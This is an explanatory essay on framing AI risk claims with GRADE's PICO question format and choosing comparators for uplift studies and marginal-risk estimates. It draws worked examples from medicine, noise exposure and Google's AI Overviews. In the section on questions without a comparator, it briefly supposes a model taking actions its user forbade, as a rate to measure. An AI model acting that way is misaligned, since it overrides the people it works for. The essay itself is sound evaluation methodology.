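# Framing AI risk questions in PICO form and choosing the comparator

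## What GRADE requires of a question

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating confidence in a body of evidence and grading the recommendations based on it. It comes from health care, where expert panels use it to write clinical guidelines. Work with GRADE starts from a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome (PICO). A claim about the dangers of an AI model needs these four parts as much as a claim about a drug does.

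Nobody can rate the evidence for the claim "this model helps novices make a biological weapon" until its terms are specified. The novices may be people who have never held a pipette, or biology graduates working outside their specialty. "This model" may be a chat service with its safeguards on (measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, such as refusals, output filters and security controls), or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. "Helps" implies a comparison, but the claim omits the comparator, which could be internet search or last year's model. "Make a biological weapon" could cover anything from writing a more accurate plan to producing a working agent. The same study might show a large effect under one of these readings and no effect under another, and people on both sides could keep citing it.

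Researchers use the term "uplift" for the improvement in a person's performance of a task when that person has an AI model, relative to a comparator. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and partly because AI safety researchers use it with risk in mind while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain.

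Uplift also appears in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies that tie safeguards to the capabilities of their models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists threat models, risk thresholds, model evaluations and safeguards among the key decisions in a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that sets a threshold of "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". This wording contains a loose comparator, but it doesn't define how much uplift is material, an omission the same review criticizes.

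### What a GRADE rating measures

The GRADE Working Group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people unhappy with the grading systems then used in health care. According to the group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use the GRADE system. Its defining feature is that it separates how sure we are of an effect from how strongly anyone should recommend acting on it. Earlier systems often combined these two judgements.

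The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) uses sepsis to show that the certainty of evidence does not by itself determine what to recommend. No randomised trial had compared rapid with delayed antibiotic treatment, so the evidence was of low quality. A guideline panel would still very likely make a strong recommendation for rapid treatment, because the benefits clearly outweigh the downsides. A regulator could likewise restrict an AI model even while judging the evidence of uplift from it to be weak.

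GRADE has four levels of certainty. The handbook's definitions come to this:

| Level | What the raters believe about the true effect |
|---|---|
| High | It lies close to the estimate, and they are very confident of that |
| Moderate | It probably lies close to the estimate, but could be substantially different |
| Low | It may well be substantially different from the estimate |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different from the estimate |

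Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Five problems can then lower the rating, each by one or two levels: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness (a mismatch between the studies and the question), imprecision and publication bias. Three features, such as a very large effect, can raise it. Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings require judgement, and that two careful reviewers can reach different levels from the same studies. They argue that the system's merit is that both reviewers must explain their reasons.

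GRADE rates the evidence on each outcome across all the relevant studies, rather than rating each study. A study therefore has no single rating, and a reader who wants one has usually not settled on an outcome. The handbook gives the example of a set of trials in which everyone knows which patients received the drug. That knowledge can bias the diagnosis of a stroke but can hardly bias the recording of a death, so raters may mark down the evidence on stroke but not the evidence on mortality. Similarly, an uplift trial could provide fairly good evidence on whether novices write better plans but very poor evidence on whether they could carry them out.

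The evidence on a new AI model may well be one small trial, which GRADE users can still rate. On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, where the system's developers answer questions, a reviewer complains that a single trial with very few events is rated too highly because one study can't be marked down for inconsistency. The developers reply that raters should rate it anyway, because people considering the treatment need to know how certain the evidence is, and should compare the trial's size with the number of participants a properly planned trial would need. If the trial falls far short of that number, raters can take off two levels for imprecision alone.

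More recent GRADE guidance defines certainty more precisely, as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a stated threshold or inside a stated range. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids, compared with no corticosteroids, for patients who caught pneumonia outside hospital. The pooled trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If raters want to know whether the drugs reduce deaths at all, the threshold is zero. The interval excludes zero, so they don't lower the certainty rating for imprecision. If they want to know whether the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval crosses the threshold and they lower the rating. They wouldn't lower it for a threshold of 5 deaths per 1,000, because the whole interval lies beyond that threshold.

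The trials are the same each time, and only the question changes. It is therefore hard to gather evidence about "material uplift" when the term is undefined, because the raters would have to decide for themselves what number counts as material.

### The four parts of the question

The population is the group of people whose results the question is about. The intervention is the thing whose effect one wants to know. The comparator, which many AI researchers call the baseline, is the alternative one measures that effect against. The outcome is the result that matters to the decision-maker.

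"Does heparin help patients with cancer?" is a bad medical question. Heparin is a drug that prevents blood clots. If a trial showed fewer clots, someone could answer yes without mentioning an increase in serious bleeding, because nobody had asked about it. The question also doesn't specify whether the other patients received nothing or a rival drug. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, uses a better version in its training slides: in patients with lung cancer, what is the effect of heparin, compared with no heparin, on the risk of clots in the veins, death and bleeding, and on the burden of treatment? A reader can compare each part of this question with a given study and see where they don't match.

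The handbook has several rules for writing such questions, and perhaps the most useful is that each question should lead to an action. For example, a doctor can act on the answer to one of its model questions, "Should oseltamivir versus no antiviral treatment be used to treat influenza?" Cochrane's slides add that questions should come from practice and not from whatever evidence happens to exist. For the weapon claim, this means finding the decision it would inform. A company deciding whether to release a model to the public might ask roughly this question: among people without laboratory training, does public access to the model with its safeguards on, compared with internet search alone, raise the chance that someone produces a dangerous pathogen within a year?

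No study will measure that outcome, but it still belongs in the question. *GRADE guidelines* (2011), an article in the Working Group's official series, requires a question to specify every important outcome, whether or not research on it exists. Readers can then see where evidence is missing. If the question used an outcome that someone has measured instead, readers could forget that it was a substitute.

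Time and setting go inside the four PICO parts. Time belongs in the outcome ("mortality at one year") or the intervention, and setting belongs in the population ("women in low income countries"). Some writers add a T for time or an S for study design to the acronym, but Schünemann and colleagues call such additions neither helpful nor necessary. They advise against fixing the study design because people often do not know what kinds of studies exist when they write the question. This advice suits AI risk well, because randomised trials are scarce in that field and a question that admitted only trials would often have no evidence to answer it.

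A question needs to name its comparator whenever the comparator is not obvious, and with AI models it seldom is. In the uplift studies that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes, some participants have the internet and a language model while the rest have only the internet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also gives the group without AI web search, documentation and other ordinary tools, and adds a condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the people contribute anything. Both choices are sensible, but web search is one of several possible comparators, and the dispute over marginal risk is largely about which one is right.

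### Missing outcomes and crowded comparators

Schünemann and colleagues name two common errors in framing a question. One is leaving out outcomes that matter to patients, typically adverse effects. The other is leaving out relevant alternatives, which they consider a particular problem when a guideline has a global audience. Someone assessing an AI model's biological risk may make similar errors, such as counting the help it gives attackers but not the help it gives vaccine developers, or comparing release with no release without considering release to vetted users.

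Using several comparators at once can make a recommendation ambiguous. In the handbook's example, a panel is writing recommendations for patients with a certain kind of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) who are being treated without invasive procedures. The panel is considering three anticoagulants: fondaparinux, heparin and enoxaparin. The evidence might be of high quality for heparin and of low quality for fondaparinux. If the panel simply recommends "anticoagulants", a doctor cannot tell whether it means that any of the three is better than none, that all three are equally good, or that one is preferable to the others, and these claims rest on different comparisons.

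The same confusion could arise with three AI models. Suppose three studies each compare a different model with internet search, and each finds that the model helps novices more. Readers might conclude that all three models are dangerous, but the effect sizes would be a poor basis for ranking them, because no study compared one model with another and the participants and tasks may have differed. A regulator who wants to know whether a fourth model adds anything to the three already available would also have little direct evidence.

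GRADE users split a question that has several comparators. The GRADE handbook calls for a separate summary table for each comparison, covering all its outcomes. Each table can have one row per important outcome and no more than seven rows, according to *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook by Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues. A claim that compares an AI model with internet search, older models and rival models therefore becomes three questions, each with its own table. The certainty of the evidence can be moderate in one table and very low in another.

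### Which guidance is current

The handbook's rules date from its last full update in 2013. The GRADE Working Group is replacing it with the *GRADE Book*, which has been online since 2024 and should supersede the handbook completely by the end of 2026. The Book already has newer versions of the chapters on framing questions, outcomes and certainty, so anyone who wants to cite the framing rules as official guidance should check its wording first.

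A second source is Core GRADE, a series of seven articles that the medical journal BMJ published in 2025. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) explains that twenty years of separate papers had left users with guidance that was out of date and badly organised. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed instructions for writing PICO questions and keeps all four parts. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "target PICO" for the question that a decision-maker needs answered, and limits the series to comparisons of one intervention with one comparator.

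Core GRADE takes the viewpoint of an individual patient, which fits AI risk poorly because most of the people a misused model would harm are not its users. But Guyatt and colleagues say the principles also apply to decisions about populations and public health, in the opening of the series' first article, as reproduced in the forum notice *BMJ: Series on Core GRADE* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2025).

### GRADE and PICO on AI claims so far

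A brief search of preprints found no paper that applies GRADE or PICO to a claim about AI risk, which is weak evidence that none exists. Two related works, the 2024 rubric and the 2025 review of frontier frameworks, score companies' policies rather than the evidence that a model raises some risk.

The GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE approaches" and sets minimum requirements for claiming to have used GRADE. For example, assessors must explicitly consider every reason for rating the evidence up or down, and they must give a rating for each critical or important outcome. Some of the requirements refer to health effects, which makes them difficult to apply to AI risks. An AI assessor who borrows the question form and the reasons for rating down would do better to say so than to claim a GRADE rating.

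The other difficulty comes from people who run uplift studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that outcome measures should follow from an explicit model of the risk, which is close to what PICO requires. But it also argues against treating uplift as a single yes-or-no finding, and it makes observation of how volunteers behaved with the AI system a primary outcome. GRADE doesn't need a yes-or-no finding, since its users rate an estimate and its distance from a threshold. The observations are harder to fit in because they yield no estimate of effect. They probably belong under the GRADE Working Group's separate definition of certainty for reviews of qualitative research, which is how reasonably a finding represents the thing studied.

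The nearest published use is *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of 2,289 machine-learning studies of systems that send different inputs to different models or components. It adapts GRADE's five reasons for rating down certainty for use in benchmark research. Its descriptive findings start at high certainty, whereas GRADE's usual starting level for evidence about effects depends on whether the studies were randomised. Claims that one family of methods outperforms another start at low certainty, partly because each study's researchers chose their own baselines. All of these claims end at low or very low certainty.

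## Defining the population and the intervention

### Starting from the decision

The writer can start from the GRADE rule that a question should lead to an action. *Types of questions and evidence tables*, a help page for GRADE's companion software, GRADEpro, has a template for the most common kind of question. The template begins with "Should" and leaves gaps for an intervention, a comparison and a health problem or population. "AI" doesn't make sense in the first gap, because an intervention has to be something people can do or refrain from doing, such as publishing a model, selling access to it or banning it.

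The rest of the question depends on which decision it informs, even when the model is the same. If a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the intervention is permanent access to the model, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. The model's refusals offer little protection, since a skilled user can often train them away. The population is everyone who can run the model or knows someone who can.

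If the developer plans to offer the model as an online service instead, the intervention is the service as customers would find it, with its refusals, filters and account bans. The population is everyone who can open an account, including people who will try to get round the filters. A study in which volunteers used the model with its safeguards off would fit the decision about releasing the weights fairly well, but would be only indirect evidence for the decision about the online service.

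When a company is deciding whether to tighten security around a model, the model is the same either way, so the intervention is the added security against theft. The population is the people who might try to steal the model, such as state-backed groups and employees with access. Results from student volunteers would be of little use in judging whether the security works, though they might help to show how much harm a theft could do.

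A government might also consider restricting every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The intervention is then a rule, which also covers models nobody has built yet. The question should include the losses to researchers and businesses that lose access. Evidence on one existing model would support the rule only if the other models it covers were likely to have similar effects.

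### The people who use a model and the people it may harm

In a drug trial, the patient who takes the drug is usually also the one who benefits or suffers from it. When someone misuses an AI model, other people get hurt, so "population" could mean either the people who misuse the model or the people they hurt.

Users differ in knowledge, resources and intent. Novices may lack basic knowledge that a model can supply. Trained scientists already have that knowledge, so a model may mainly save them time. State-backed groups have staff, money and laboratories, so a model might add little, or it might speed up a large programme. Ordinary users mean no harm, but there are so many of them that even a rare bad effect could matter.

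Suppose a trial finds that 10% of novices with a model complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, against 5% of novices without it. To estimate the effect on its country's residents, a health ministry would also need to know how many people would attempt the procedure, whether they could buy the materials, whether the police would catch them and how far a pathogen would spread. The trial's result would imply five more successes a year if 100 people a year attempted the procedure under the conditions of the trial, and none if nobody did. Conversely, a year without attacks wouldn't show that the model is useless to novices, because perhaps none of them tried.

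*Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2023) offers a question form that keeps these groups apart. The guidance is for assessors at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), who often have to follow a hazard through several species. The form has five parts: agent, pathway, receptor, intervention and output (APRIO). The agent causes the effect, the receptor experiences it, and the pathway is the sequence of events between them. An intervention is a deliberate measure to change the exposure or its consequences. The output is the form of the answer, such as a probability.

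One example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a fungus that grows on nuts and seed crops. When farm animals eat contaminated feed, a related toxin gets into the milk that people drink. Clay in the feed can reduce how much poison the animals absorb. A study of cows can show whether the clay works in cows, but assessors need further evidence to estimate its effect on human health. In a case of AI misuse, the model would be the agent, the person misusing it part of the pathway, and the public the receptor.

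APRIO has no letter for the comparator, which is a serious drawback for AI questions. More and colleagues also acknowledge that its expected advantages still need to be confirmed in real assessments. It seems simpler to keep PICO, write one question for each group of people, and then explain how the answers fit together. Thomas, Kneale and colleagues, in the Cochrane handbook chapter *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address*, describe logic models as a way to document how an intervention should work and to refine the questions about it. A logic model for a misuse claim would start with access to the AI model, followed by an attempt at misuse, a successful attempt, and harm to people. Readers could then see which steps had evidence.

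### What to state about the intervention

*A primer on systematic reviews in toxicology* (Hoffmann, de Vries and colleagues, 2017) defines an exposure by the substance or radiation, the route (by mouth or through the skin, for example), the duration and the relevant range of exposure. A single dose on the skin and a daily dose by mouth for life could have quite different effects, so "exposure to chemical X" is too vague a description. In an AI risk question, "access to the model" is too vague in the same way.

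A usable description of the intervention includes the model's version and the date, because a developer can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. It also includes whether the safeguards were on and, if so, whether users were trying to defeat them. It lists the tools available, since a model that only writes text is a different intervention from the same model with web search, specialist software and scaffolding (the surrounding program that lets a model work through a task in many steps). The length of access matters because people may get better at using a model with practice, so a trial that lasts an afternoon could understate what someone would gain over two months.

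User training is easy to misclassify. Skills people already have are part of the population definition, while any coaching researchers provide is part of the intervention. If only the group with the model gets coaching, the trial measures the combined effect of the model and the coaching.

When the intervention is a safeguard, the question must also specify whether it concerns a test or real use. More and colleagues illustrate this with high-pressure processing, which kills bacteria in food. An experiment can show how much a given pressure, applied for a given time, reduces the number of bacteria in milk. It is a separate question whether using the technique at a particular step in milk processing lowers older people's chance of listeriosis, a food-borne infection. Similarly, a filter might block 99% of the dangerous requests in a test set but prevent few attacks if the people it stops switch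 to another model.

### How much to group together

Schünemann and colleagues consider breadth the most challenging decision in framing a question. Their test is whether the effect on the key outcomes is plausibly about the same size across all the patients and interventions in the question. Their example is antiplatelet drugs, which make blood less likely to clot. A review could cover only patients who have had a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply), or everyone with any disease of the blood vessels. It could also cover a narrow range of aspirin doses or every antiplatelet drug. If the drugs work better after a heart attack than in patients with diseased leg arteries, a single estimate for everyone will be inaccurate for at least one of these groups.

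"Large language models" is much too broad a population because it includes both small models that run on a phone and the largest commercial systems, which are unlikely to help an attacker equally. An average across them would probably overstate the danger of the small models and understate that of the large ones. A better population might be models that score within a stated range on a named test of biological knowledge, with safeguards off and web search on. This grouping still relies on the assumption that a model's score tracks how much it helps people.

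"Novices" is harder to judge, and the answer may depend on the outcome. A history graduate and a biology student might both use a model to write a laboratory plan. If both end up with roughly what the model would have written by itself, the history graduate has gained more because they started with less knowledge. In the laboratory, the biology student could gain more because they can act on advice that the history graduate can't follow. A single estimate for "novices" would hide both differences.

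People with different starting risks may need separate questions even if an intervention has the same relative effect on all of them. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of warfarin, which lowers the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) but is inconvenient and can cause serious bleeding. The case for taking it is much stronger for patients at substantial risk of stroke than for those at minimal risk. Similarly, if a model doubled everyone's chance of success at a dangerous task, a novice might go from 1% to 2%, a gain of one percentage point, while a trained scientist might go from 30% to 60%, a gain of 30 points.

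Narrow questions are especially limiting with AI, because developers replace their models quickly and an answer about one version may arrive after most people have stopped using it. Medical reviewers often start with a broad question and name in advance the subgroups in which they expect different effects. An AI review could cover all models released since a given date and plan separate analyses by capability, safeguards and user experience. The reviewers would need to name these subgroups early, because anyone who chooses subgroups after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one with a large effect. Hoffmann and colleagues accept changes to a question if reviewers document and justify them, but say that nobody should change it after extracting the data.

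Reviewers who use this approach still have to judge what to pool. In medicine, biology gives them some reason to expect similar effects across a group of patients or drugs. No comparably developed theory predicts which people will gain most from which AI models, so broad groupings in AI deserve more suspicion.

### AI as an exposure

Researchers in environmental and occupational health often study things that nobody administered, such as noise or polluted air, so they replace the "intervention" in PICO with an "exposure", which gives PECO. *The Navigation Guide*, a systematic review of the industrial chemical PFOA, has a typical PECO statement. The participants are people studied before or during pregnancy or development, the exposure is PFOA, the comparator is people with lower but not necessarily zero levels of PFOA, and the outcomes are birth weight and other measures of fetal growth.

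PECO suits an AI question about an unintended effect in people whose amount of use nobody assigned. One example is whether chatbots make their users lonelier, when those users decide for themselves how much to use them. The same chatbot would be an intervention if a health service offered it to patients with depression. Evidence on an exposure is usually harder to interpret, because people who were already lonely may use chatbots more. Heavy users would then be lonelier than light users even if chatbots had no effect.

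With an exposure, the hard part is often deciding which levels to compare. Morgan, Whaley and colleagues (2018) found no framework for doing this, so they wrote one in *Identifying the PECO*. Its five scenarios depend on what people already know and what they need to decide. They illustrate each scenario with a question about noise and hearing. The chatbot questions below are invented counterparts.

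| Situation | Noise and hearing | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Little is known about how the outcome changes with exposure | Among newborns, the effect of each additional 10 dB of noise during gestation | Among adult chatbot users, the effect of each additional 30 minutes of daily use on loneliness |
| Reviewers don't know which levels to compare, so they take them from the studies they find | Among newborns, the highest noise exposure during pregnancy versus the lowest | The quarter of users who chat most versus the quarter who chat least |
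| Another population provides a level for comparison | Among commercial pilots, the noise of their work versus the noise in quieter occupations | Among users of companion chatbots, their usual daily use versus the usual use of general-purpose chatbots |
| Earlier research has linked a particular level to harm | Among industrial workers, noise below 80 dB versus 80 dB or more | Less than two hours of use a day versus two hours or more, if research had linked two hours to harm |
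| A measure could lower exposure by a known amount | Among the general population, noise 20 dB lower than now versus current noise | Daily use 20 minutes lower than now, which a reminder to take breaks might achieve, versus current use |

Morgan and colleagues don't rank these approaches, but in practice the kind of research in the top row has to exist before anyone can properly write the other questions. For example, a regulator who wanted to limit chatbot use to two hours a day would need some idea of how loneliness changes with use, and might find that it doesn't rise steadily.

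The PFOA review, an example of this exploratory research, found that each additional nanogram of PFOA per millilitre of blood serum or plasma was associated with a birth weight 18.9 grams lower. Morgan and colleagues point out that a decision-maker might prefer to know which level of exposure causes a dangerous fall in birth weight. To answer that, reviewers would have to decide how large a fall is harmful. Someone studying chatbots would likewise have to decide how much additional loneliness matters.

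Comparing the heaviest users with the lightest has a different weakness, because what counts as heavy or light use depends on who is in each study. The heaviest quarter of office workers in one study might chat less than the lightest quarter of companion app users in another. Morgan and colleagues let reviewers choose the levels after looking at the studies, if the protocol describes in advance how they will choose them.

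The 80 dB question would help someone set a legal limit, while the 20 dB question would help someone estimate what a new, quieter road surface could achieve. Morgan and colleagues caution that evidence about noise levels is only indirect evidence about the road surface. The same caution applies to break reminders. People who already chat 20 minutes less than others may differ from people who cut down because of a reminder, and the reminder may irritate users or send them to another app.

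The test of breadth also applies to exposures, and "hours of use" may well fail it. An hour with a chatbot could mean help with a spreadsheet or a conversation about a divorce. Noise researchers mostly avoid this problem because decibels measure a single physical quantity.

### Questions without a comparator

Some useful questions about AI have no comparator. For example, the answer to "How often does this model take an action that its user has forbidden?" is a rate. The 2023 guidance by More and colleagues includes a form for such questions, called PO (population and outcome), which EFSA uses for matters such as prevalence and incidence.

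The population in a PO question can be something other than people. *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* (More, Bambidis and colleagues, 2020) separates descriptive studies, which record how often something occurs, from analytical studies, which measure how one thing relates to another. It notes that the descriptive methods may also work for non-living items such as food. A set of conversations or test runs could therefore serve as the population. Researchers would need to define that set carefully, because a model might disobey in 3% of the runs that testers designed to provoke it and in almost none of its ordinary work.

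A question about how common an exposure is can leave out both the comparator and the outcome. *Towards a framework for systematic reviews of the prevalence of exposure* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2022) describes reviews of this kind for the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. One of its sample questions is what proportion of workers worldwide had long working hours in 2016. An AI version might be what proportion of teenagers talk to a chatbot every day.

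Researchers may measure an exposure relative to a limit, such as the smallest amount an instrument can detect, but Pega and colleagues are clear that this limit is not a comparator. Neither is the score above which a classifier labels a conversation as harmful.

Pega and colleagues also depart from GRADE's usual treatment of inconsistent results. The true prevalence of an exposure varies with place and time, so they don't think reviewers should rate the evidence as less certain when they find variation they expected. Rates of disobedience probably vary between versions of a model and between kinds of task, so a reviewer could predict some of the differences before looking at the data.

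Another EFSA form, PIT (population, index test, target condition), is for questions about the accuracy of a test. For example, if the question is how well a monitoring program detects attempted fraud in a chatbot's conversations, the conversations are the population, the program is the index test, and attempted fraud is the target condition. A comparator is necessary only if the question is whether this program is more accurate than another.

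A rate alone can't show whether a model has made anything better or worse. If 3% of a chatbot's answers to medical questions contain a dangerous error, its users may be safer or in more danger than they would have been without it, depending on where else they would have gone for advice.

### Three claims rewritten as far as the comparator

"Open models help hackers" could inform a developer's decision about whether to publish a model's weights. The population might be people who want to break into company networks and have no professional experience of computer security. A second question would be needed for the companies they attack. The first would begin: among these people, does six months' access to the weights of this version, with its refusals removed, software that lets it run commands and no coaching, compared with …

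"Somebody could steal this model and do terrible things with it" matters to a company that is considering whether to pay for better security. The intervention is the security, and the description has to be specific enough for someone to carry out. Among state-backed groups and employees who might try to steal the weights, does restricting access to 20 named staff and blocking large transfers of data for two years, compared with …

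"Chatbots are making people lonely" is a claim about an exposure. A regulator who was thinking about a daily limit for companion apps might begin: among adults who live alone and use a companion chatbot at least once a week, does chatting for two hours or more a day over a year, on a version that remembers earlier conversations, compared with …

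## The possible comparators and what each one measures

In the question about lonely chatbot users, the natural comparator for chatting two hours or more a day is chatting for less than two hours. The question about theft can use present security as its comparator. The question about would-be hackers has no obvious comparator. Without the new model, they might have only a search engine, or they might have an older AI model, a free model that is nearly as good, or a friend who hacks networks professionally. How dangerous the new model looks would depend on which of these it is compared with.

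### Notation for marginal risk

Let S be the set of tools people already have, and let R(S) be the risk when those tools are available. R has to refer to one outcome in one population over one period, such as the chance that somebody in the population breaks into a hospital's network within a year. For a new model m:

marginal risk of m = R(S with m) − R(S)

R(S with m) alone is the total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk easier to measure because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Researchers can measure the difference between two groups' success rates on a task, but converting it into a difference between two probabilities of catastrophe requires much of the same missing evidence.

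If developers release two models in turn and both stay available, their joint effect is the sum of two steps:

R(S with m₁ and m₂) − R(S) = [R(S with m₁) − R(S)] + [R(S with m₁ and m₂) − R(S with m₁)]

R(S with m₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens with any number of models.

The sum of the models' marginal risks doesn't depend on the order of release, but each model's share of it does. Suppose two companies build equally capable models and nobody gains anything from having both. The first model released accounts for the whole increase in risk, and the second has a marginal risk of zero. A low marginal risk may therefore mean only that another company released a similar model earlier.

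### Internet search and the tools of a past year

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides comparators into two types. A pre-AI comparator leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI comparator includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

Internet search without AI is the usual pre-AI comparator. Comparing a model with it measures what the model adds for people who would otherwise have no AI. This comparator suits a government deciding whether AI models need special rules, or a developer that wants to know whether its model has reached a dangerous level of capability. However, it leaves out the alternatives people have today. A trial could find that a new model triples novices' success rate compared with search, even if a free model from last year would have tripled it too.

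A comparator fixed to the tools available in a past year is useful for tracking risk over time. Assessments from 2025 and 2027 are comparable if both use the same baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey of practice among the industry body's large member developers, says that such a baseline provides consistency but objects that threats change over the years, partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

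How much this objection matters depends on what the other group gets. If researchers give one group the tools of 2023 and another group the same tools with the new model, the difference in results is the effect of the model, R(S₂₀₂₃ with m) − R(S₂₀₂₃). If the second group gets everything available in 2026, the difference is R(S₂₀₂₆ with m) − R(S₂₀₂₃), which also includes the effects of other AI models, cheaper laboratory equipment and whatever else has changed. This second difference may be the better guide to how worried a government should be, but it doesn't show how much the new model contributed.

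Stating only the year is also too vague. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* gives the technology of 2023 as an example of a comparator without modern AI, but Williams and colleagues describe a comparison with the models available in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, so researchers following the first description would withhold it from the control group, while those following the second would supply it. A question should list the tools and give a month.

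Re-creating the conditions of a past year is difficult because developers retire old models, websites change, and volunteers recruited in 2026 may have learned things from chatbots that they would not have known in 2023. An archived open-weight model is easier to restore than an old version of the web.

### Search engines that write answers

Internet search is no longer reliably free of AI. Google places AI Overviews, summaries written by an AI model, above the links for many searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out that the overviews are part of the default search page, whereas people have to choose to open a chatbot. Volunteers told to use Google and avoid chatbots may therefore read AI-written answers even if they comply.

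How often people using Google would see an AI overview depends heavily on what they type. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of them, but for nearly 65% of those phrased as questions and 39.9% of those about science (WashU, 2026). Other audits found far higher overall rates. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports overviews for 97.0% of its 499 English queries, and *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) reports them for 84% of its queries about pregnancy and baby care.

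The choice of queries probably explains much of this spread. Someone trying to work out a laboratory procedure is likely to type long questions, so the higher figures seem a better guide to what a control group would see. Dangerous topics could be an exception. The pregnancy audit found that Google had suppressed some overviews, often ones with anti-vaccination or anti-abortion content, and Google may do the same for questions about pathogens.

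How often searchers see AI answers also depends on the search engine and the language. In the 2026 audit, the Chinese search engine Baidu produced AI overviews for 82.0% of Chinese queries but 4.0% of English ones. Two trials could both report "internet search" as their comparator even if one control group saw AI answers on most results pages and the other saw almost none.

Search results can also change during a trial. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that the share of brand-name searches showing an AI Overview stayed near 27% for most of the month, then reached 90.5% on 27 September. The figure itself isn't much use here, because DemandSphere sells search-tracking tools and hardly anyone in an uplift study would search for brands. But if Google made a similar change to scientific queries halfway through a study, the early and late participants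 would have had different comparators.

If the overviews help, the control group does better and the measured effect of the new model shrinks, even though the model is as useful as before to someone without any AI. The overviews could also do harm. Montgomery and his colleagues checked 98,020 claims from the overviews against the pages they cited, and about 11% lacked support or contradicted the source. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found in browsing data from March 2025 that when an overview appeared, people were less likely to click on a link and more likely to end their session. Some may stop before they reach the page that would have helped them most.

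Researchers who want a pre-AI comparator therefore have to block the AI overviews and check that the block works. Even then, some ordinary links will lead to pages written with AI. Researchers who want to know what people could do today should leave the overviews on and record the search engine, language and dates. This comparator includes some AI help, but probably not from the most dangerous model available, so it is neither pre-AI nor fully post-AI.

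### The developer's previous model

A developer often wants to know whether an upgrade changes anything. The comparator for this question is the previous model, and the difference between the two models measures the effect of the upgrade. If the safeguards were adequate for the old model and the new one is barely more capable, they may still be adequate.

The weakness is that small steps add up. In an invented example, 2% of novices complete a dangerous task with internet search. A developer then releases four models in turn, and each multiplies the success rate by 1.5.

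| Best tool available | Success rate | Rise over the step before (percentage points) | Ratio to the step before | Ratio to internet search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 2% | – | – | 1 |
| First model | 3% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second model | 4.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Third model | 6.75% | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Fourth model | 10.1% | 3.4 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles the success rate. No model reaches that threshold when the developer compares it with the previous model, but the second model does when the comparator is internet search, and the fourth reaches about five times the search rate. The rises in the third column add up to about 8.1 percentage points, which is the difference in success rate between the fourth model and search.

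The outcome also depends on how often the developer releases a model. If the developer had skipped the first and third models, the second would have been 2.25 times as good as search and the fourth 2.25 times as good as the second. Both would have crossed the threshold, although novices would have ended up with the same tools. Under a rule of this kind, frequent small releases are less likely to cross the threshold than rare large ones.

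If the developer had instead promised stronger safeguards for any rise of two percentage points or more, the third and fourth models would have crossed that threshold even when compared with their predecessors. A question about "material" uplift therefore needs both a comparator and a scale. Using percentage points doesn't solve the problem, though, because a developer could also keep every step below two points.

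The calculation assumes that the old model stays available. If the developer withdraws it when the new one comes out, the upgrade is a replacement, and its effect is R(S with m₂) − R(S with m₁). This difference could be negative if the new model has much better safeguards.

### The best model already available

A company that wants to publish a model's weights may argue that people can already download something equally capable. To check this, assessors need a post-AI comparator, usually the best open-weight model or a competitor's service. The difference in results between the new model and the comparator measures how much the new model adds to what people can do now. If the difference is close to zero, withholding the model may prevent little harm.

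Comparing a new model with existing models leaves out the risk that earlier models have already added, which is the main reason people object to this comparator. It can also overstate how easily people would use an existing model instead. Williams and colleagues note that an attacker may not know which model is most dangerous, or may find it hard to switch.

An open-weight model is a more stable comparator than a competitor's online service, because the competitor could tighten its filters or close the service at any time. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model for as long as they like, including with its refusals removed.

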